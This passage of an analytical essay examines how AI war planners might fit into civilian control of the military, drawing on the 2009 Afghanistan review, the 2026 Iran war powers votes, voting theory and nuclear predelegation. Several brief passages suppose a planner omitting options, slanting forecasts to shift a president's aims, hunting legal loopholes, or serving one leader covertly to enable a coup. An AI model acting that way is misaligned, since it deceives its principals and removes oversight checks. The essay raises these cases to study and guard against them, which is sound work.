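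On November 11 Mullen showed Obama four options. One called for 85,000 troops, which everyone agreed were not available. Another called for 20,000, but General David Petraeus, the regional commander, said a war game had shown that this would not work. Obama said he would accept that if they had war-gamed it. According to Woodward, the game had consisted mostly of discussion and could not support such a conclusion, and the two officials who might have explained this, one of them Cartwright, were absent. The remaining options were 40,000 troops and 30,000 to 35,000, and the smaller was the same plan with one brigade held back for a later decision. Obama asked for another option. Gates agreed that they owed him one, but it never came, and Obama helped design the final plan himself.

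At a later meeting Obama asked what the generals would do if Congress refused to pay for 40,000 troops. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, described a fallback plan to retreat to the main population centers, train Afghan forces and keep attacking the enemy's sanctuaries. Cartwright pointed out that this was essentially the 20,000-troop option. Petraeus called it "a recipe for a slow loss", but several of Obama's aides thought it sounded workable.

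According to the Star-Bulletin's *Inside the situation room* (2009), Obama began the review skeptical of McChrystal's request for more troops, but came to favor a large, temporary buildup as he heard forecasts of what failure might bring and narrowed the mission. He did not accept the officers' version of the aim, however. In the argument over whether to defeat the Taliban or only disrupt them, he chose "disrupt" and defined it as weakening the Taliban until Afghan forces could manage. Minutes later, Mullen said that disruption was not enough.

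The charge that officers rigged the options is plausible but one-sided. Woodward relied on interviews and documents from people with reputations to protect, and a review of *Obama's Wars* in Strategic Studies Quarterly cautions that the book is not comprehensive. Obama told Woodward that no particular war game had decided the matter. Mullen said he had presented a range of options and recommended the best, and later said he "didn't see any other path". An officer who expects a plan to fail has an honest reason not to offer it. The historian Hew Strachan, whom Warden quotes, argued that McChrystal had to build his strategy from the bottom up because neither NATO nor the United States had stated its political objectives clearly. A National Defense University study, described by NDU Press (2020), found that senior officers, civilians and even the president were caught in dysfunctional struggles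 over Iraq and Afghanistan.

An AI planner could keep an option from a president without anyone deciding to withhold it, if its scoring rule ranked the option fifth and the briefing had room for only four. It could also support its top-ranked option with a thousand simulated war games, which a president would find even harder to question than the single war game in 2009.

### Leaders who keep only the legal last word

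Even when nobody hides information, a president may defer to advice because it looks scientific. In *The New Unequal Dialogue* (2020), the strategist Antulio Echevarria expects AI analysis to have this effect. Civilians can override officers partly because military advice has been a matter of opinion. The Pentagon's civilian leaders, for example, could dismiss General Eric Shinseki's troop estimate for Iraq as one man's view. Echevarria thinks they would have found that harder if the figure had come from a respected analytics program with a large database of past campaigns. He also imagines General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 assessment of the war in Afghanistan with the same backing.

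Civilians would still decide under the Constitution, but they would have little to gain from contradicting the analysis, since a leader who overruled it and lost would take all the blame. Officers would face similar pressure, because a court-martial could ask why a commander had ignored the official recommendation. Echevarria warns that the military could become supreme in practice, though not in law, and that leaders might drift from Cohen's unequal dialogue back to leaving officers alone.

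Civilians could buy their own analysis. Echevarria expects this to start an arms race in which the argument shifts to whose software is more trustworthy. The company with the best record would join the politicians and officers as a third party to the dialogue, and would not necessarily strengthen the civilian side.

Echevarria calls the essay speculative, and parts of it are out of date. He was writing about programs that find patterns in data, before language models could draft a campaign plan. He also expected the military's advice to gain credibility first, but a president can now ask the model the generals use the same question. This weakens the officers' advantage and makes the third party more important. Central Command's planners used Palantir's platform and Anthropic's model in the Iran war, so two private companies had already influenced how options reached commanders.

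His argument also depends on analysis earning its authority by being right. A program can build a record of good advice on supply convoys within months, but there are too few wars for it to build one on war aims. The danger is that leaders will trust its advice on whether to fight because its advice on supply has been excellent.

### One plan or several

There is little direct evidence on how planning staffs respond to machine-made plans. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the Army War College in July 2025. In a game on July 18, one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier experiments. Once the rules allowed it, the players immediately asked it for solutions. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team noticed the flaw half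 an hour into play, but one member still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team took so long to change the plan that it nearly lost the game.

In the other exercise, on July 1, Army strategists in training drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. They never considered Taiwan, and Donovan didn't bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. But the students made the same omission, and neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned Taiwan, so this one case cannot support so broad a claim. The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which suggests that they did not simply anchor on it.

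Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no comparison with teams given a flawed plan by a human colleague, who might have been just as hard to contradict. GPT-4o is long out of date, and a current model would be more likely to notice the missing resources. But better models may not eliminate the anchoring, because people have less reason to check a planner that is usually right. In the puzzle study, people who saw only the model's usual message accepted most of its mistakes.

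*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes a more encouraging experience at U.S. Forces Japan, where Christopher Denzel and his colleagues used language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven, to plan a campaign. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy, often at once and under different authorities. The models repeatedly produced tidy accounts of the command's purpose. Each looked defensible but failed in a different place, usually because it made one role subordinate to another.

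Because new versions took little effort, the planners could compare the failed ones and see that no single account would fit. They advised the commander to stop looking for one and accept three roles, each with its own mission and priorities. If they had refined only the first version, they might have given the commander a neat hierarchy that nobody had chosen.

Denzel's main worry is that models produce balanced plans, with evenly weighted objectives that hide the need to choose between them. Such plans can also mislead a planner that learns aims. If the president approves one, the planner may infer that the president weighs the islanders, the fleet and the ally equally, when the president has not noticed that these aims conflict.

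This is one planner's account of his own work, without measurements or a comparison group, and he doesn't describe the rejected versions in detail. His team also had time to revise and no opponent, so the number of plans isn't the only difference from the War College game. Still, his account suggests a practical use for a machine's ability to produce plausible plans quickly.

### Keeping the menu open

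Denzel's remedy is to show commanders several framings of the problem together with the places where each one breaks. For the island, a president might see this:

| If the war is about | The planner would favor | Where the framing breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Landing at once | The islanders may die in the fighting |
| The islanders' safety | Blockade and talks | The neighbor may keep the island for months |
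| Preventing another invasion | Sinking the fleet in port | The ally may leave |
| The alliance | Whatever the ally will support | The ally may support nothing that works |

This shows the choice that a single recommendation hides, but the planner still writes the table and could omit a framing, as everyone omitted Taiwan, or describe one unfairly. Offering more options isn't enough either, since Obama had four on November 11 and considered only one of them real. One test would be to include an option only if the forces can carry it out and it is the best choice under some aim a reasonable leader might hold. The 85,000-troop option fails because the troops did not exist. The two middle options together count as one because they served nearly the same aim.

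Leaders can also repeat Obama's question about Congress by forbidding the planner's top-ranked plan, asking for the next best, and then forbidding that one too. Software can do this 20 times in an afternoon without the resentment a general may feel.

A second planner that can't see the first one's plan could catch omissions. If each planner misses the best option 20 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it only 4 percent of the time. If half of each planner's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss it about 11 percent of the time. A second copy of the same model would share most of its blind spots, so the government would need a different developer, different data and a staff that reports to somebody else. Cartwright filled this role in 2009, and his option reached Obama only because the White House sought it out. Rival planners would also bring in more of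 the companies Echevarria worries about, and a president could pick whichever planner agreed.

Another safeguard is for leaders to state their priorities before the planner shows them anything. Wilcox and Metcalf want staffs to think a problem through before consulting a model, and a president could do the same. But leaders need to see options and their estimated costs before they can give guidance. A president who ranks priorities without knowing the costs is guessing, and may later feel bound by the guess.

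The conflict is smaller if the early statement is provisional. Before the first briefing, the president might write half a page of aims and limits: get the border back, keep the ally, lose no more than 500 soldiers, stay off the mainland. The planner would present its options, with the estimated losses and expense of each. The president could change any part of the statement but would note what prompted the change. Suppose after two briefings the president wants the broad campaign because the planner put the chance of another invasion within three years at 70 percent. The staff would know from the president's note to check that forecast. If a second planner put the chance at 25 percent, the president should hear why the estimates differ before ordering the campaign.

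The planner should not treat the half page as a fixed goal, because it would then have an incentive to hide news that might change the president's mind. Its builders could reduce the opposite incentive, to slant forecasts so that the president changes aims, by having a separate program make the forecasts and grading that program only on accuracy. That program would gain nothing directly from the president's choice of aim, but someone would still have to decide which of its forecasts the president saw first.

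## Several authorities at once: executives, legislatures and allies

Most governments divide authority over war among several people and bodies, and allies bring aims and limits of their own. If the president writes that half page of aims before the first briefing and the legislature votes for a different set the same week, the AI planner could interpret both correctly and still be unable to determine which to plan for.

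### Who decides what an American war is for

The U.S. Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and fund it, but it doesn't specify who chooses a war's political aim. In practice, presidents have usually chosen it, while Congress has argued about whether they may fight and for how long.

After Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973 to gain more control over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorization must notify Congress within 48 hours and stop after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. The law states that it gives the president no new authority, although people sometimes read it as permitting 60 days of war. Section 5(c) also lets Congress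 order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without the president's signature.

That last power is probably unenforceable. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can create legal duties only through measures it presents to the president. Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, which has the force of law, but the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president supported by slightly more than a third of one chamber can continue a war that majorities in both oppose. By contrast, either chamber can refuse new funds by a simple majority. Congress used its control of funds against the bombing of Cambodia in 1973.

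The executive branch claims that a president may use force without Congress's approval if it serves important national interests and the fighting is too limited to count as a war. On that theory, the president could probably order the limited strike on the island, but not the broad campaign to remove the neighbor's government. The planner therefore can't always identify its principals before planning, because the plan may determine who has to agree.

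German law defines the legislature's role more explicitly. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve armed deployments abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government submits a mandate stating the task, the area, the maximum number of troops, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the mandate but not amend it, and can later recall the troops. In an emergency, the government may deploy troops before seeking approval.

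German governments normally have a majority in the Bundestag, so open conflict between the two is rarer than in Washington, but the votes can be harder to interpret. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on joining the American-led campaign after the September 11 attacks to a confidence vote in his government. He won by 336 to 326, partly because some Green members who opposed the deployment voted yes to keep the government in office. A planner that treated every yes vote as support for the deployment would have misread those members' views.

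### Twenty-one votes on Iran

Congress voted 21 times on whether to restrain President Donald Trump in the 2026 Iran war, six times in the House and 15 in the Senate, according to a New York Times count in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). The early votes mostly followed party lines. In the first, one senator from each party voted with the other side, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). The House came within one vote of passing a resolution in mid-April, according to AP's *House rejects effort to withdraw U.S. forces from Iran war* (2026).

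The 60-day deadline fell on May 1. According to The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution*, Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with the April ceasefire, although attacks and an American blockade of Iranian ports continued. At a session summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, called this argument implausible. A few more legislators then turned against the war.

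On June 23, both chambers had passed the same resolution under section 5(c) for the first time. The next day, the Senate refused to take up a joint resolution (Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 851* (2026)). All later attempts failed in the Senate, most recently after the November midterm elections (IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026)).

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Vote | Outcome | Source |
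|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Senate | 47–53 | Rejects limits on the war | JURIST |
| April 16 | House | 213–214 | Rejects withdrawal | AP |
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Brings a joint resolution out of committee | Anderson |
| June 3 | House | 215–208 | Passes a concurrent resolution | Anderson |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Passes the same concurrent resolution | IANS |
| June 24 | Senate | 47–50 | Refuses to take up the joint resolution | Voteview |
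| September 15 | House | 220–204 | Passes another concurrent resolution | IANS |
| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Rejects one that the House had passed earlier | IANS |
| November 19 | Senate | 48–51 | Rejects the House's September resolution | IANS |

The June resolution did not end the war. American strikes resumed in July, and Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would seek a House vote to sue the administration (The Philadelphia Inquirer). *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the advocacy group NIAC Action sued in September to have the war declared unconstitutional. Courts usually avoid such disputes, but Anderson argues that a concurrent resolution might make them more willing to hear one because it shows that Congress objects. It also weakens the executive branch's claim that Congress has tacitly accepted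 presidential wars.

An AI planner would have trouble inferring Congress's wishes from the Senate's votes on June 23 and 24. The Senate told the president to end the war, then declined to take up a measure that could have legally required him to do so. Two Republicans switched sides between the votes, after Trump berated them at a lunch. The planner could conclude that senators wanted to protest without ending the war, or that some wanted to end it and gave in to pressure.

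The resolution also stated no war aim. It directed Trump to remove American forces from hostilities, except to defend against imminent attack, and left open whether he should bargain over the uranium or the strait. A planner could read it as a limit on the president's plans but would learn little about what Congress wanted to achieve.

The day after the June 23 vote, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion, nearly $70 billion of it for the Pentagon, mostly to cover the war (Xinhua's *White House asks Congress for 87.6 bln USD funding* (2026)). A vote on funding would have been better evidence of what legislators would accept, although a member who opposed the war might still vote to replace the missiles used in it.

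### Allies with their own limits

NATO's war in Afghanistan shows how national limits can bind a commander who nominally controls every country's troops. Governments lent their contingents to the alliance but kept ultimate command, and many attached caveats, which restricted where and how their soldiers could fight. Germany kept most of its troops in the quieter north. When British, Canadian and Dutch soldiers met heavy fighting in the south in 2006, NATO could not move the Germans there on its own authority. A contingent's senior national officer could also refuse an alliance order, which officers called playing the "red card".

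In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman found that coalition governments tended to impose tighter restrictions, because parties that disagreed about the war could agree to take part in a limited way. Where one president or one party was in charge, the restrictions depended more on the leader. France, for example, loosened its restrictions after Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Jacques Chirac as president in 2007.

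A caveat may reflect a bargain within an ally's cabinet more than the cabinet's war aim. Suppose the nervous ally in the island war sends minesweepers on condition that they stay out of the neighbor's waters. The planner can obey that rule without knowing whether the ally fears casualties, an election or a wider war. But it would need to know the reason to judge whether the ally might relax the rule later.

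The United States and Israel began the Iran war together, and both presented it as pre-emptive self-defense. Their interests overlapped more on Iran's missiles and nuclear program than on what followed. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz became a leading American aim, but Israel's ports are on the Mediterranean and the Red Sea, so closing the strait hurts Israel less directly. Israel has also resumed fighting Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group in Lebanon, which threatens Israeli towns far more than American ones. These differences don't prove that the governments disagreed on any particular plan, and allies have good reasons to hide disagreements from an enemy.

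Allies can also disagree about when to stop. In June 2025, at the end of an earlier war with Iran, Trump announced a ceasefire. When Israel prepared to respond to an Iranian violation, he publicly told it to bring its pilots home. In 2026, the Senate's joint resolution would have let American forces keep intercepting Iranian retaliation against partner countries. If Israel had kept striking Iran, American crews might have continued those interceptions even after Congress ended the American offensive. A planner that considered only the American aim could miss that possibility.

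### When two principals want different wars

The assistance game has a version for this situation. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), one machine serves *N* people, each with a private payoff *Rᵢ*, and tries to maximize some combination of them:

*W*(*R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*_N)

*W* might be the sum of the payoffs or the payoff of whoever does worst. Each person still tries to maximize their own payoff, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

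On the island, let the executive want aim B, removing the neighbor's government, and the legislature want aim A, restoring the border. The payoffs are the same as before. If the planner gives the executive a weight of *w* and the legislature the rest, the two main options are worth

- limited strike: 60(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 60 − 50*w*
- broad campaign: −100(1 − *w*) + 80*w* = 180*w* − 100

| Executive's weight | Limited strike | Broad campaign | Plan |
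|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | −10 | Limited strike |
| 0.6 | 30 | 8 | Limited strike |
| 0.7 | 25 | 26 | Broad campaign |
| 0.8 | 20 | 44 | Broad campaign |

The plan switches at a weight of 160/230, or about 0.70. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier case of a single president, where the broad campaign became the better choice once the probability of aim B reached that figure. That probability described the planner's uncertainty about the president's aim, and more evidence could correct it. Here both principals have stated their aims and the planner believes them, so further questions would not reveal the right weight. Choosing the weight means deciding how much each branch should count, so an engineer who set it to 0.75 would be settling a constitutional question.

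The result also depends on the units, and nobody has shown that 60 points for the legislature equal 60 for the executive. If the planner doubled all of the legislature's payoffs, the switch point would move from 0.70 to 0.82. The planner could avoid choosing a weight by maximizing the payoff of whichever side does worst. This would select the limited strike, which gives each side at least 10. But that rule is also a constitutional choice, since it gives each side something close to a veto.

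Each principal also has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the weight is 0.6, so an honest planner recommends the limited strike. The executive could report that the broad campaign is worth 120 under aim B instead of 80. The planner would then value the campaign at −40 + 72 = 32, slightly more than the strike's 30, and switch. The legislature could reverse the switch by reporting that the campaign is worth −110 to it instead of −100. After a few rounds, the reports would show which side exaggerated more but little about what either wanted.

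Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people showing a robot how to move around a small grid. The second person did best by being honest when the two had similar goals, but when their goals differed, that person could gain by demonstrating stronger preferences than they had. Computing the best exaggeration took very little time, so difficulty would not deter anyone from trying it.

Their remedy is to make people live with what they demonstrate, so someone who pretends to love a bad option has to put up with it during the demonstration. In a second paper that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that if payoffs are whole numbers no larger than *M*, and people care more than *M* times as much about their own demonstration as about what the machine does next, demonstrating honestly is always their best strategy. In an election with three voters and three options, the share of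 preferences that could tempt a voter to be dishonest falls from a third to a ninth when voters care equally about the demonstration and what the machine does next.

This remedy is poorly suited to war, because legislators usually care far more about the plan than about the vote or briefing in which they state a preference. A vote can still be informative if it carries a penalty. Trump called the four Republicans who voted against him on June 23 "losers", so their votes were probably sincere. But the remedy requires a penalty for dishonesty in particular. The two senators who switched the next day faced a penalty for opposing the president, whether or not their opposition was sincere.

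### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two results in voting theory are relevant, though both are easily overstated. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that combine several people's rankings into one group ranking. With three or more options, no rule can do all of the following: work for every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator.

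Majority voting can fail in the island case. Suppose the executive, the legislature and the ally each get one vote, and the legislature shares Weinberger's view that a country should commit either enough force to win or none.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive** | Broad campaign | Limited strike | Hold |
| **Legislature** | Hold | Broad campaign | Limited strike |
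| **Ally** | Limited strike | Hold | Broad campaign |

In pairwise votes, a two-to-one majority prefers the broad campaign to the limited strike, the strike to holding, and holding to the campaign. The group therefore has no overall preference for the planner to find, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine which option is chosen.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out compromise or show that every group is this confused. For example, if the legislature instead wants aim A, it ranks the limited strike first, holding second and the campaign last, and the strike beats both alternatives. The theorem also doesn't apply to averaging, because averaging uses the strength of each side's preferences as well as their order, but somebody has to choose the weights and units.

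The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a rule can select any of three or more outcomes, either one person always gets their way or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. Fickinger and colleagues extend the result to machines that learn from demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people giving them. So developers can't solve the problem by designing a better questionnaire, and averaging is also vulnerable to misreporting.

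The theorem doesn't predict how often people will lie. To benefit from lying, a principal needs some idea of what the others will report, and being caught might ruin later negotiations. With only two options, such as approving or rejecting the limited strike, a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to misreport. A planner could therefore reduce manipulation by asking for a yes or no on one plan at a time, although whoever chose the plan would gain influence.

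Even honest principals may reveal too little if they name only their favorite plans. Suppose a blockade worth 50 under aim A and 40 under aim B is added to the options. Neither side would name it as its favorite, so a planner given only their favorites would miss it. Yet the blockade has the highest weighted average whenever the executive's weight is between about 0.25 and 0.79, so finding it would make the exact weight much less important.

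### Four ways to build the planner

Builders could have the planner follow the chain of command alone, average everyone's payoffs, treat limits set by legislatures and allies as constraints, or report the conflict and wait. These designs would produce different results with the original three options.

| Design | Result on the island |
|---|---|
| Chain of command alone | The broad campaign |
| Average | The limited strike if the executive's weight is below 0.70, otherwise the broad campaign |
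| Constraints | The limited strike, if the legislature has banned operations on the mainland |
| Report and wait | Plans for both aims, but no attack |

Following the chain of command is the simplest option and the closest to current practice. Everyone knows who gave the order, and the planner doesn't have to interpret the Constitution. The planner also can't play its principals against each other, as Golby says officers sometimes do with Congress and the president. But it would plan the broad campaign just as readily after a vote against it.

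The danger is greatest if the planner is loyal to one person rather than to an office and the law. A president who wants to fight an unlawful war now needs thousands of officers, lawyers and clerks, some of whom may refuse, resign or testify to the legislature. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI systems could remove this check by replacing those people. A planner that hid its work from everyone except the president would remove the check even if its plans were militarily sound. Legal prohibitions that the president can't change and records that legislators can inspect would help.

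Averaging takes account of how strongly each side feels and can find compromises such as the blockade. But it has no basis in American law as a way to make the final decision, because Congress doesn't have a fixed 30 percent say in a war. Congress's influence changes abruptly at thresholds, such as the majority needed to refuse money or the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Averaging also gives each side a reason to exaggerate, and near a weight of 0.70 a small error would change the whole plan. It would be more useful for suggesting plans that the principals could accept or reject.

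Constraints fit the law better than weighing the branches against each other. The planner would pursue the president's aim but discard any plan that broke a binding limit set by the legislature or used an ally's forces in ways the ally had forbidden. German mandates are already close to this form. People can check whether a plan exceeds 3,000 troops or leaves the permitted area more easily than whether it weighs two branches fairly.

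This design works badly when people dispute whether a limit is binding. After June 23, the planner's limits would have depended on whether the concurrent resolution had legal force. Most lawyers think it did not, but Demand Progress, a campaign group, argued that it was binding and that *Chadha* does not settle the matter. A planner looking for the best permitted plan would also search for loopholes. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the Brookings group that the administration might argue that a blockade or "defensive" strikes are not hostilities, and he rejected both arguments. Software could generate dozens of such interpretations in an afternoon. Too many limits can also leave no workable plan, as NATO commanders sometimes found.

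Reporting the conflict leaves the choice to people. The planner would tell the executive and the legislature that their aims require different campaigns, explain what each would involve, and prepare for both. Legislators would have to see secret plans, perhaps through a small committee, and a president might forbid that. Waiting can also be worse than a partial agreement. In the island case, both sides prefer the limited strike to waiting, and the planner should tell them this instead of treating the whole war as disputed. The executive might still refuse the strike to pressure the legislature to accept the broad campaign.

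Waiting is especially ambiguous once a war has begun. In June, it could have meant continuing current operations, which favored Trump, or suspending them, which favored the majorities in Congress. Twenty-one votes have not settled the question, so a planner told to wait for agreement might not get it before the war ends.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which the planner takes orders through the chain of command, treats settled legal limits as constraints, and reports disputed ones to both branches. During a dispute, it could keep helping to defend forces and civilians under attack but would not plan new offensives for immediate use. It would use averages only to search for compromises. The weakest part is the pause on new offensives, because it would let a legislative majority halt a campaign without passing a binding law, and an enemy could exploit the delay.

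Congress could write such a default into law, but the president could veto it. The annual defense bill might be a more realistic route, and Bridgeman suggested using it to define "hostilities". During Trump's first term, majorities in both chambers opposed American involvement in the war in Yemen but could not override his veto. They later put some limits into defense bills, and Trump accepted them because he needed the money and authority the bills also provided.

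## When leaders cannot be reached or have been killed

An AI planner that takes orders through a chain of command needs someone at the top to give them. An enemy can prevent this by cutting communications or by killing the leaders, as the United States and Israel did in Iran on February 28, 2026. Nuclear-armed states have prepared for this since the 1950s, because a surprise attack could destroy a government before it gave an order. They differ in how much they decide in advance and how much they leave to the survivors.

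### Eisenhower's instructions

Under predelegation, a leader authorizes others in advance to act if they cannot reach the leader. President Dwight Eisenhower first applied it to the air defense of the United States, then widened it in May 1957. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed orders that followed. A few top commanders could use nuclear weapons if the enemy had attacked the United States or major American forces abroad and they had no time or means to consult the president. An attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

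Eisenhower decided in advance which commanders could act and after what kinds of attack. They had to judge whether an assault was "major", whether they still had time to ask, and how to respond. An early draft, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited them to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately.

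Eisenhower had the drafts tightened so that nobody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wanted the deputy defense secretary to meet the commanders and confirm that they were of "one mind" about the text, a step close to a backbrief. The authority ended as soon as a commander could reach the president "or other person empowered to act in his stead".

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* says that Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, could act on its own only if there had been an authenticated nuclear attack on the United States and it had no way of contacting the Joint Chiefs. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* says that the commander had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The National Security Archive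 points out that nobody could recall a long-range missile after launch.

Later versions of the orders gave commanders less discretion. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that until October 1968 the orders called for an almost automatic full strike if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The strike would have hit both the Soviet Union and China, no matter which had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. "This was dangerous," President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser told him. Johnson changed the orders to allow a limited response against the country that had attacked and to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Three presidents had approved versions of these instructions by then, and it isn't clear from the available documents why the change took so long.

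### The British letters

Every new British prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (Il Post, 2026) calls this one of the job's least known but most important tasks. According to Forces News, each letter can contain one of four orders: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or go under American or Australian command. Nobody has confirmed that list, and when a journalist asked the Ministry of Defence about it in July 2026, the ministry replied that it held no such information (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). Officials don't keep old letters, so historians can't learn whether the last six prime ministers gave the same order.

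Whereas Eisenhower specified the attack and left much of the response open, a British prime minister specifies the response in a letter, and the submarine captain has to judge whether the attack has happened. Gower (2019), a retired admiral who oversaw the policy, explains in *United Kingdom* that the prime minister can name deputies to decide if the prime minister dies. A captain opens the letter only after a long series of checks suggests that an attack has destroyed the leadership and much of the communications network. In 1983, captains began the process after either an evident nuclear attack on Britain or four hours without naval communications, according to Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort*. They first opened an admiral's letter, which gave the conditions for opening the prime minister's.

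Britain's nuclear-armed submarines have no electronic locks that need a code from outside, because a code held in London might be destroyed along with the city. Britain therefore relies on the crew to follow the procedure. The prime minister's letters to the submarine commanders can deter an enemy even if the prime minister has secretly ordered no retaliation, since the enemy can't know that.

### Perimeter

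The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to retaliate after its leaders had died. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff switched the system on by sending part of the missile unlock codes to a radio bunker.
2. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
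3. If they found both, the equipment put together a launch order. A small team in the bunker carried out a few mechanical steps.
4. Special rockets took off and flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. Missiles below could launch without their own crews doing anything.

American intelligence watched a test on November 13, 1984, but took it for two ordinary missile flights.

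Former officials disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch. Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, told the journalist Thompson (2009) that the people in the bunker "can" launch, stressing the word. General Varfolomei Korobushin, formerly of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that nobody needed to push a button (Hines and Mishulovich, *Summary of Interview*). But in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the engineer Viktor Surikov recalls designing an automatic trigger that the chief of the general staff rejected on Korobushin's own advice. Surikov's account fits Yarynich's and suggests that Korobushin may have described a design that never entered service, though all three men were recalling secret work years later.

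If Yarynich is right, the leaders decided in advance to make retaliation possible but left a junior officer to decide whether to carry it out. That officer would have known little beyond what the sensors showed.

Thompson told National Public Radio that Perimeter's builders mainly wanted to restrain their own leaders (KPBS, 2009). A Soviet leader who saw missiles on a radar screen had perhaps ten minutes to respond. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to find out whether the missiles were a flock of geese, knowing that retaliation was still possible. Thompson thinks this made the world safer. Blair was more worried that the system might launch by accident in a crisis, and wanted both countries to dismantle such systems. Perimeter could have reduced the danger of a hasty decision while adding a new way for a war to start by mistake.

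### Succession in the United States

Succession rules determine who will decide, but not what that person will want. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the vice president becomes president if the president dies, resigns or is removed (Neale 2020, *Presidential Succession*). A federal law continues the line through the leaders of the two chambers of Congress and then the cabinet. Everyone in the line must meet the constitutional requirements for a president, such as being at least 35. The attacks of September 11, 2001, raised the fear that one strike could kill most of the people in the line, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession*.

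Officers need to know quickly who has taken over, because only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). Even in peacetime, a government can get the succession wrong. In March 1964 the United States had no vice president, and the Speaker of the House was next in line. But notes from President Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs that month named Defense Secretary Robert McNamara as the person with nuclear authority, as Burr points out.

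### Iran after February 28

The strikes of February 28 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with the defense minister, the chief of the general staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. By the next day, an interim council had taken over the leader's functions, as the constitution requires. On March 8 Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader.

Iranian forces kept firing during the gap, and some of their strikes hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. On March 1 Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that this was "not our choice". He said Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026)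 and Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026) all reported these remarks.

All three outlets relied on one interview, so they confirm what Araghchi said but not that it was true. He had a reason to blame isolated units, since Iran might need Oman as a mediator again. He also said the government had already told its forces to be careful about targets. Either some orders were reaching them, or he meant orders given before the strikes.

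If his account is right, the advance instructions kept Iran fighting without its leaders but did not stop its units from hitting a country it did not want to hit. The instructions may have lacked what Klein calls an anti-goal, or the units may have ignored one. An AI planner working from the same instructions might have made the same mistake faster.

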